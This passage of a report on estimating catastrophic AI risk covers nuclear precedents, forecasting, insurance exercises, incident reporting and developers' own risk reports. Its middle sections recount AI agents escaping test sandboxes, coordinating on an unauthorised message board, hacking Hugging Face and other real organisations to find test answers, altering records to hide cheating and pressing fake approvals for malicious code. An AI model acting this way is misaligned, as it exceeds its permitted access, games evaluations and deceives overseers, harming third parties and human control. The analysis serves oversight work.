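Critics attacked the study at once. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued in 1977 that it had probably underestimated both the likelihood and the consequences of accidents. The NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which was harder to dismiss as partisan. The group praised the method but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It was confident only that the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainty in those probabilities,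 partly because data were scarce and partly because the study team could not properly quantify failures with a common cause. It also found that the staff had evaded some good criticisms, and that the executive summary made reactors look safer than the body of the study justified.

In January 1979, NRC (1979) accepted these findings and withdrew its endorsement of the summary. It no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable, though it still supported wider use of the method. About two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Although its overall estimate had lost credibility, the study had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident.

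Later accidents allow a rough check on risk estimates for individual nuclear plants. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compared the most pessimistic of the usual estimates with the world's record of 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year).

| Type of accident | Estimated rate per reactor-year | Expected number | Actual number |
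|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 1.5 | 3 to 5 |
| Large release of radioactivity | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 to 0.15 | 2 to 4 |

The actual numbers depend on whether the three reactors damaged at Fukushima in 2011 count as one accident or three.

These counts are small, so they are weaker evidence against the estimates than they first appear. If the true average were 1.5 core-damage accidents, chance alone would produce three or more about 19% of the time. The large releases are stronger evidence, because two or more would occur only about 1% of the time if the true average were 0.15. But one of them was at Chernobyl, a Soviet design very different from the reactors the estimates described. Without Chernobyl, only Fukushima remains, and the same average would produce at least one large release about 14% of the time. Sornette and colleagues themselves warn against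 drawing broad conclusions from so few accidents.

Estimates also depend on the period chosen. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* points out that most core damage happened in the industry's early years, often at experimental reactors, and that the US rate fell fivefold between 1992 and 2005. An average over the whole record may therefore overstate the risk from today's plants.

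Sornette and colleagues had more data on the cost of accidents, from 99 nuclear incidents and accidents. Events costing over $1 billion had been about a hundred times as frequent as the older risk curves implied. In these data, losses ten times as large were only about a fifth as frequent, so a few disasters account for most of the damage. After Chernobyl, the rate of incidents fell by about 70%, but the proportion that became very costly did not noticeably change. Sornette and colleagues suspect that the models missed cascades, in which one failure sets off others. The data mix different kinds of nuclear facility, so the hundredfold figure cannot be used to correct the estimate for a particular plant.

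### What carries over to AI

Breaking a risk into steps can reveal weaknesses even when the estimate of the total risk is wrong, as it did before Three Mile Island. This supports using AI risk models to choose between safeguards. The nuclear record also gives good reason to distrust narrow uncertainty ranges, especially where failures share a cause, and short summaries that sound more confident than the analysis behind them. Improvements that prevent many small incidents may also do little about the rare one that escalates.

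AI assessors lack most of what made the nuclear estimates correctable. Engineers had failure rates for pumps and valves, and reactors keep much the same design for decades. AI assessors have no comparable data on the steps in a bioweapons plot, and the model they studied may be obsolete within months. Unlike a faulty valve, a human attacker looks for ways around the safety system, and a misaligned model might too. AI assessors do have the advantage that they can run a model thousands of times a day at little cost. Even so, there is more reason to distrust a similar figure for AI than there was to distrust the 1975 totals.

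### Scoring forecasts on nearer events

A partial check is to test the same forecaster or risk model on something that will happen soon. Ord and colleagues recommend this where a model also predicts smaller and more common disasters. SaferAI's cyber estimates can be checked this way because they include ordinary crime. The nuclear record shows why this check is not enough on its own, since a model could predict the number of small incidents well and still be badly wrong about the largest.

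Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Over many questions, the average score separates good forecasters from bad ones.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes is a very slow way to tell which forecaster is better when the events are rare. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% a year and another puts it at 5%. After a year without a catastrophe, their scores differ by only 0.0025. It would take about 60 such years for the evidence to favour the more optimistic forecaster by 20 to 1.

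The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, has tried scoring people's forecasts on questions that can be settled sooner. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. One question concerned an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Both the superforecasters and the AI experts had badly underestimated the pace of progress, with the superforecasters giving this a 2.3% chance of happening by then and the AI experts 8.6%.

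The institute's follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that had been resolved. It found no clear link between people's accuracy and how much long-term risk they expected. The scores were therefore a good reason to doubt everyone's forecasts of timing, but they did not show whose estimates of catastrophic risk to believe.

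### Comparing independent estimates

When groups working separately reach similar estimates, each estimate becomes more credible, but groups' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe differ widely. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the long-term forecasts from a forecasting tournament, which defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

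| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The participants debated for months and had incentives to persuade one another, but the groups hardly moved closer. Their forecasts also predate ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of how much informed people disagree than of the risk today.

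In a later project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. After eight weeks, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The groups disagreed more about how quickly the world changes and how much proof an extraordinary claim needs than about what would happen in the next few years, so even good short-term evidence was unlikely to close much of the gap.

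Larger surveys of experts don't show whether such estimates are accurate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. Another group of respondents, asked only about cases where this happened because humans could not control AI, gave a median of 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so at least some of these answers depended on the wording. People who build AI systems also have no special record of predicting social disasters.

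Forecasts are more useful to assessors when they concern a particular threat and depend on a measurable condition. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Bridget Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the *Virology Capabilities Test*. Most of the experts expected AI to do this only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

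By the experts' own reasoning, then, the median estimate should have risen fivefold almost at once. They also thought that strong safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together bring the risk back down to about 0.4%. Nobody can check the 1.5% directly, and at that rate the world would most likely go decades without such an epidemic. But the forecast tied a stated rise in risk to a test result, and it showed that the experts were years behind in their view of what AI could do.

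Agreement between groups would also need careful interpretation, because experts who read the same papers can make the same mistakes, much like the 27 versions of the program. A comparison is most informative when the groups use different methods, such as a step-by-step risk model and a forecasting tournament, and no group sees another's answer before giving its own.

### Pricing disasters in advance

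Insurers also have to make estimates for events that have never happened. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes adapting a US programme that requires insurers to do this for terrorism. Congress created the programme in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, to share extreme losses between insurers and the government.

Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires all but the smallest relevant insurers to estimate their losses from it. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia and launch a cyberattack on a large cloud provider at about the same time. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash and tells insurers to assume that cloud service returns within a week. Each insurer calculates its losses from its own policies, and the Treasury receives only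 combined, anonymous figures. Recamara (2026), in *TRIA has never paid a claim*, reports a total of $14.6 billion in insured losses, 88% of it in a type of coverage that the programme was not designed to handle. Even if the total is wrong, it is useful to find such a gap before an attack.

Carpenter and colleagues want the government to run a similar exercise for AI. War games about AI disasters already exist, but they don't usually produce systematic estimates of losses. Insurers have the staff and data to make these estimates, and experience making them with their own money at stake. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, and more than 700 companies may have taken part in 2017. Some existing work would also apply directly, because a week without a major cloud provider costs about the same whether or not the attackers used AI.

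The exercise estimates how bad an event would be if it happened, but not how likely it is. If the Virginia attack had a 1% chance each year, the expected insured loss would be $146 million a year. At 0.01%, it would be $1.46 million. The exercise therefore does not narrow the forecasters' disagreement about probability. The programme has never paid a claim, so no real attack has tested its loss estimates. Insurers considering AI also have little historical data, which Carpenter and colleagues call the core challenge of insuring it.

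They also acknowledge that an AI catastrophe might be global and set off further disasters, which would make it much harder to price than one attack in Virginia. They argue that the only way to find out is to try, and a trial seems well worth the cost. Attacks on cloud services, power grids and banks would be sensible first scenarios, because insurers already know a good deal about what such failures cost. In a pandemic or a loss of control over AI, insurance might not cover most of the harm, so the insurers' total would leave it out.

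## Evidence from use: monitoring, near misses and incident reports

A developer can estimate risk partly from what its models and their users have already done, whereas forecasters and insurers have to start from an imagined disaster. This evidence includes no catastrophes, but it can correct the inputs to a risk estimate, such as how many people attempt an attack, how often a safeguard stops them, and what a model does when it has access to real systems.

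### Where the evidence comes from

Most evidence about misuse comes from staff who review the conversations that classifiers flag. These reviews can show what people try to do with a model, which no test before release can. But serious attempts are rare. As an invented example, suppose that 10 conversations in 10 million come from people planning a biological attack, and that a classifier catches nine of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Reviewers would have to read about 10,000 innocent conversations to find the nine dangerous ones. They also learn nothing about someone who gives up after one refusal and switches to a model running on their own computer.

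Threat intelligence investigators connect such cases by linking accounts, comparing notes with other companies and working out who is behind an operation, as Anthropic did for its report on the operations it disrupted up to August 2026. An assessor can use their findings to check assumptions about who attacks and how skilled they are. However, the findings only cover attackers who were caught, and the most skilled may not be among them.

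Bug bounties pay outsiders to find flaws in safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get its model to answer ten biosecurity questions it was supposed to refuse. A successful claim proves that a safeguard can fail. If nobody claims the prize, that is much weaker evidence that the safeguard works, because people who intend to use a flaw have little reason to report it.

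Logs of internal use are probably the best source of evidence on loss of control, since a company's own agents often have access that customers' agents lack. But the logs help only if somebody reads them. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic found its three security incidents by going back through old test runs. It began the search on 23 July and had found all three by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so evidence of it had been available for about three months.

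Many developers also monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This works only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had accidentally trained models on their chain of thought in a fraction of runs. It tries hard to avoid this because such training may teach a model to hide its reasoning.

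Outsiders sometimes notice a problem before the developer does, but developers can't rely on this. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed that a Claude model had broken into its systems. Staff who are willing to take the risk can report things that logs don't record, such as a manager ignoring a warning.

### How nuclear regulators use near misses

Nuclear regulators also have few disasters to learn from, so they study near misses. In 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began a programme that analyses precursors, which are events that removed some of the protection against a meltdown without causing one. The Lewis group, which criticised the 1975 reactor study, had recommended this approach.

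The analysts treat every barrier that failed as certain to fail in the plant's event tree. They keep the usual failure rates for the barriers that held, because a barrier that worked once might not work next time. Suppose a meltdown requires three independent barriers to fail, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. The chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. If an event disables two of them, the chance of a meltdown rises to 1 in 100, and the event is assigned that probability even if no meltdown followed.

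The Commission counts an event as a precursor if this conditional probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if at least one in a thousand. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002, workers discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid down to a thin inner lining. The Commission's analysts estimated the added chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. Adding up such figures for all plants gives a rough index of the industry's safety, even in years without an accident.

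### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and relied on isolating the agents from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the agents got around this isolation and shared what they learned on an unauthorised message board. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. No human had directed the agents to attack a real company. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

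OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents from reaching the internet without permission. In late May, an internal team saw an agent doing this and using a message board. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the same kind of activity, but OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that on-call staff saw no need to stop the test. After an outage on 4 July, the security team took the compromised system offline and removed the agents' access, but the leaders handling that response didn't understand the significance of the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

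OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's AI-assisted monitoring with detecting the attack. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

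OpenAI investigated with help from the security company CrowdStrike. It also let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spend six days on its premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The outside review raised the estimated number of attacking agents from one or two to about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

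But the review covered only 26 June to 13 July, so it missed the warning signs in May. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. The public therefore has independent evidence of what the agents did, but relies mostly on OpenAI's account of why nobody stopped them.

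### How close it came to serious harm

A precursor analysis starts by listing the barriers.

| Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| Training to stay within the task | Failed for many agents, though some refused to take part |
| Isolation from the internet | Failed, and failed again after repairs |
| Monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Not running on these tests |
| Security alerts at OpenAI | Worked in June and early July, but testing continued or soon resumed |
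| Hugging Face's monitoring | Detected the attack, but only after agents had got in |
| Shutdown by OpenAI | Worked once OpenAI understood what was happening |

The harm stayed limited largely because the agents were looking for test answers, which led them to a company that stores datasets rather than, for example, a hospital network. Nobody had designed this as a safeguard, so an analyst shouldn't assume it would limit the harm in another incident.

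To cause a catastrophe, similar agents would need an aim that led them to do serious damage, a target where such damage could kill many people, and enough time before someone stopped them. If the chances of these were 1%, 5% and 20%, the conditional probability of catastrophe would be 1 in 10,000. These figures are invented, and no database of failure rates exists that could supply real ones. If each were uncertain across a tenfold range, the result could be anywhere from about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 300. By the nuclear programme's standards, an incident anywhere in that range would count as a precursor, and one at the top would count as a significant precursor. This is a reason to take the incident seriously, though the calculation does not measure the risk.

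The method is more useful for deciding what to fix. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved its monitors with hindsight from this incident. An alert also doesn't guarantee a shutdown, as the response on 27 June showed. The evidence therefore most strongly supports clear rules about who must stop a test after an alert, and how soon.

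The agents' test scores showed none of this. Many agents kept attacking because they believed the grader would check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the extra effort did not improve their scores. An assessor who saw only the scores would have missed the most important evidence from the test.

### Similar incidents, and what earlier assessments had found

Anthropic's three incidents began when a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that ran the test environment, left Claude models connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. In six of 141,006 runs, the models broke into the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

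The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected it but reasoned its way back to believing they were simulated. A newer research model eventually stopped. Anthropic finds this pattern somewhat encouraging but acknowledges that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

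Anthropic identified two behavioural problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It had already reported both in earlier system cards, but still relied largely on the configuration of the test environment to contain them. The company had built monitoring for its internal coding agents and described it in its risk reports. By its own account, that work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

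The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then had an incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking test in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no real-world harm, but called the margin between failure and success "narrow" in several cases. If reviewers catch nine in ten such attempts (an invented rate), the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 65%.

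OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and testing where models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, can use tools. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment as they happen, and asked its outside testers to watch their runs in real time. AISI now requires staff to justify giving agents internet access.

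Anthropic also used the incidents to design an experiment. It suspected that flawed training tasks, which a model can pass only or most easily by cheating, had contributed to the behaviour. Its researchers trained a model on 80 such tasks from Anthropic's real training environments, then put it into simulations based partly on the OpenAI and AISI incidents. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated companies. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This is good evidence that such tasks can cause the problem, though it can't show how much they contributed in July. The next assessment could check how many flawed tasks remain in training. During a review in the spring, Anthropic had flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems of various kinds.

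### What developers must report

California, New York and Illinois have enacted incident-reporting requirements (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code of Practice, as published in July 2025, sets reporting deadlines for its signatories.

| Rules | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | What becomes public |
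|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" of four kinds | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | Anonymised annual summary |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports by that office |
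| EU Code | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or fundamental rights, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No publication required |

Three of California's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

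Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

That reading is open to question. The statute excludes deception only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to alter their records to hide their cheating. A regulator could argue that the exclusion doesn't cover this deception, but would still have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

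The Office of Emergency Services replies that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The concern is reasonable, because an agency that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook a serious one. But a law that mostly covers incidents in which someone was hurt will collect very few near misses, which precursor analysis depends on. A separate, confidential category for near misses, with a longer deadline, would address much of the concern. OpenAI itself has called for a stronger SB 53. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to recommend, by 16 November, ways to expand incident reporting.

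Outside assessors may learn little even from a report that meets the threshold. Nobody can obtain it through a public records request, and the copies sent to legislators and the governor may contain redactions, according to CalMatters (2025). The public can report incidents too, but the Office must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's, according to the text that CounselStack reproduces.

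### What staff can safely report

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

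This leaves out many of the people likely to see a near miss first. An engineer who maintains the servers may have no formal responsibility for safety but might still notice agents passing messages to each other, as one team at OpenAI did in May. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but deciding to continue a worrying test may not be illegal. Contractors are in an even weaker position, although they used some of the unfiltered routes into Anthropic's models. Assessors therefore hear less from the people closest to the problem, and can't tell whether a lack of reports means that nothing went wrong.

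### Why a rising count is hard to read

California's first annual summary of incident reports is not due until 2027, so there is no official total yet. The summary will cover few companies. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only two publicly known frontier developers under the law's definition, OpenAI and xAI.

More reports could mean more harm, better detection or stricter rules. Suppose (again with invented figures) that 20 incidents happen in a year and developers find and report 10% of them. The next year, better safeguards cut the number of incidents to 10, and better monitoring raises the share reported to 50%. Reports rise from two to five even though the number of incidents has halved. An index that adds up precursors has the same weakness.

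Incident counts also depend on the unit used. The attack on Hugging Face was one incident, but it involved about 700 attacking agents and more than 17,000 recorded actions. Dates can mislead too. The OECD incident monitor's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) files Anthropic's break-ins of April to July under 1 September, so a chart of incidents by month would show a false spike in September.

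Rates are better than totals only if they measure the same thing. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8% of its runs, while Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500, a rate almost 2,000 times lower. But AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and counted any action outside the test's scope, whereas Anthropic counted only runs in which a model broke into a real system. The gap is therefore almost no evidence of which tester's models were safer, especially since both sets of runs included Mythos 5.

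Two independent searches can give a rough idea of how many incidents both have missed. If monitors find 20 incidents, staff report 10, and 5 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 10 / 5 = 40. The two lists together contain 25 incidents, so about 15 remain undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if monitors and staff tend to notice the same dramatic incidents.

A developer can also distinguish a real rise in incidents from better detection by running the same monitor over old and new logs. OpenAI did something similar after the attack, when it reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model behind it. Severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents became more common as the run went on. Better detection probably doesn't explain the increase, because OpenAI applied the same monitoring techniques to the whole run. To be compared in this way, companies would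 need to use the same monitor and the same definition of an incident, and to have kept their logs.

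## Assessment by the developers themselves

Nobody knows a frontier model as well as the company that built it, and nobody loses as much from an unfavourable finding.

### What developers know, and what they stand to gain

A developer can test a model while training is still under way, remove its safeguards, retrain copies of it and compare it with every earlier version. The developer also has the logs, the computing power and the staff who work with the model all day. For its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could probably be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. None thought so. They said the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. An outside tester with a few days' access would have struggled to learn this.

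Some facts become public only if the developer chooses to disclose them. Anthropic's August report, for example, described a case in which AI agents ran without monitoring or restrictions and with access to sensitive resources. The blogger thezvi, who often criticizes the company, had doubted that the reports would be worth much. He now says he was wrong, because Anthropic revealed much that it did not have to.

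A finding of low risk lets a company release its model, keep using it internally and put off expensive safeguards. Anthropic told prospective investors that the returns on its safety spending are unclear and that it has to keep releasing models to stay competitive, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). It also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so these warnings are not forecasts, but the commercial pressure is real.

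This pressure can bias an assessment even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose a team has five defensible ways to analyse a dangerous model, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly clearing it. If the team commits to one method in advance, it has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing the model. If it tries all five and reports the most reassuring result, the chance rises to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

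In the February report, Anthropic also weighed risks against benefits and concluded that its continued development and release of models "pass a societal cost-benefit test". It reasoned that they keep the company in a position to deploy useful AI, make safety practices workable and inform the world about the technology. This may well be right, but the main benefit listed is Anthropic's own place at the frontier, and Anthropic itself judged the value of that benefit.

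### How Anthropic writes and approves a risk report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out an unusually detailed procedure for reporting on risk. In each report, the company must explain how it chose its threat models and, for every AI model covered, present the test results, the safeguards and the evidence that those safeguards work. It must assess the residual risk from each threat, state whether it has crossed any threshold, and explain why the benefits justify the risks. It must also review safeguards that changed or lapsed since the last report, models that staff began using in that time, and safety goals it missed.

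Anthropic's experts draft the assessment. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors.

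Under the ordinary procedure, the directors and trustees receive a decision that the executives have already made. Internal critics can object but can't block the report, and the policy does not require Anthropic to publish their objections, though the company has done so before. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was published with a review by two Anthropic colleagues and another by METR.

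A stricter rule applies when Anthropic relies on marginal risk. If it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly because other companies' models pose that risk anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' in the report and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. The extra check is sensible because every developer can make this argument. However, Anthropic itself decides whether the industry's risk is high and how much the comparison mattered. In February it rated the risk low even assuming that every developer had similar models and practices, so the stricter rule did not apply.

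Anthropic may redact the public version to obey the law, protect trade secrets or privacy, or keep dangerous information from spreading. It has to disclose that each redaction exists and tries to give a reason. At least 200 employees see the full text, and all staff with ordinary clearance see a version with few redactions. Until July 2026, everyone with ordinary clearance was supposed to see the full text. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were sound.

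### When outsiders must review the report

External review is mandatory when the trust asks for it, or when a report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if it leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

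Outside review is optional in all other cases. Anthropic could heavily redact a report on models just short of the threshold and, unless the trust objected, show it to no outside reviewer. The trust did not ask for a review of the August report, according to thezvi, although METR reviewed two sections.

For a mandatory review, Anthropic must choose experts who have no financial interest in the company and who don't depend entirely on work from AI developers, and the trust must approve the choice. Reviewers receive the report, almost unredacted, within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticise the company's conduct as well as its reasoning, provided they don't reveal confidential information. But the executives approve the report before the reviewers see it. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete the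 external review before the board and the trust begin theirs.

The definition of "highly capable" became a practical problem in November 2026, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the automated-research threshold but judged that its newest model had not. Because the rule on mandatory review applies to models, whether a significantly redacted next report needs a review may depend on whether Anthropic attributes the company's overall acceleration to a particular model. The policy's plan for this threshold includes external review by at least one disinterested party, whether or not the report is redacted, but a footnote describes the plan as an overview of commitments made in other sections. It is therefore unclear whether a review would be required.

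### A threshold that is hard to measure

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research covers two cases. In the first, models could replace its whole research staff at a cost within a factor of five of the staff's. In the second, the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation, and further acceleration seems likely. The new pace must be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest such pace it has seen over at least three generations of models.

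Double the rate of progress here means two normal years of progress in one year. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, effective scale grows 9-fold (3 × 3). At double the rate, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

This standard is demanding. If computing power still grew only 3-fold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold for the total to reach 81-fold, which equals three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). AI would have to triple the pace of that progress, the part it can most easily speed up, to double the total pace.

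Squaring the normal rate also magnifies any error in measuring it. If Anthropic knew the 9-fold figure only to within a factor of two, the normal rate could be from 4.5-fold to 18-fold, and the doubled rate from about 20-fold to 324-fold. An 80-fold year could then be far above or far below the threshold, depending on the true normal rate.

It is easier to ask staff about their productivity, but productivity is not the same as research progress. In the February survey, the median employee estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 made them 100% more productive, with answers ranging from 30% to 700%. Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling what researchers put in doesn't necessarily double progress. Engineers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait just as long for computers to finish their experiments.

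A doubling in the rate of progress would also take time to detect. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so three months at double speed would add 7 points instead of 3.5. That difference is smaller than the five points by which Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record, so a quarter of doubled progress could look like one unusually good model. Anthropic's wording lets it act on a doubling it only expects, which is prudent, but outsiders would find an expectation even harder to check than a measurement.

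Even when progress has clearly accelerated, the cause can be hard to establish. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

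In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Things may have changed in a few weeks, or AI may be contributing a lot while other sources of progress slow down, which would keep the index steady. The second possibility would not cross the threshold under Anthropic's July wording. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the underlying data, and such different accounts from one company are a poor basis for a risk estimate.

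### What Anthropic concluded about automated research

In February Anthropic rated catastrophic risk from automated research "very low", mainly because it thought Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to do all the work of its researchers. The tests behind this judgement were already becoming less informative. The model scored at or near the maximum on most of the tasks in one AI research set. On another set it scored 0.613, just above the threshold of 0.6. Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher if the model had scored below that threshold.

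Anthropic therefore relied on its staff survey and on plots of how fast its models had been improving. The plots suggested steady progress, but the company had low confidence in them. The survey result is also weaker than it looks, because even if the 16 respondents had been a random sample, their unanimous answer would be compatible with about one in six of their colleagues disagreeing.

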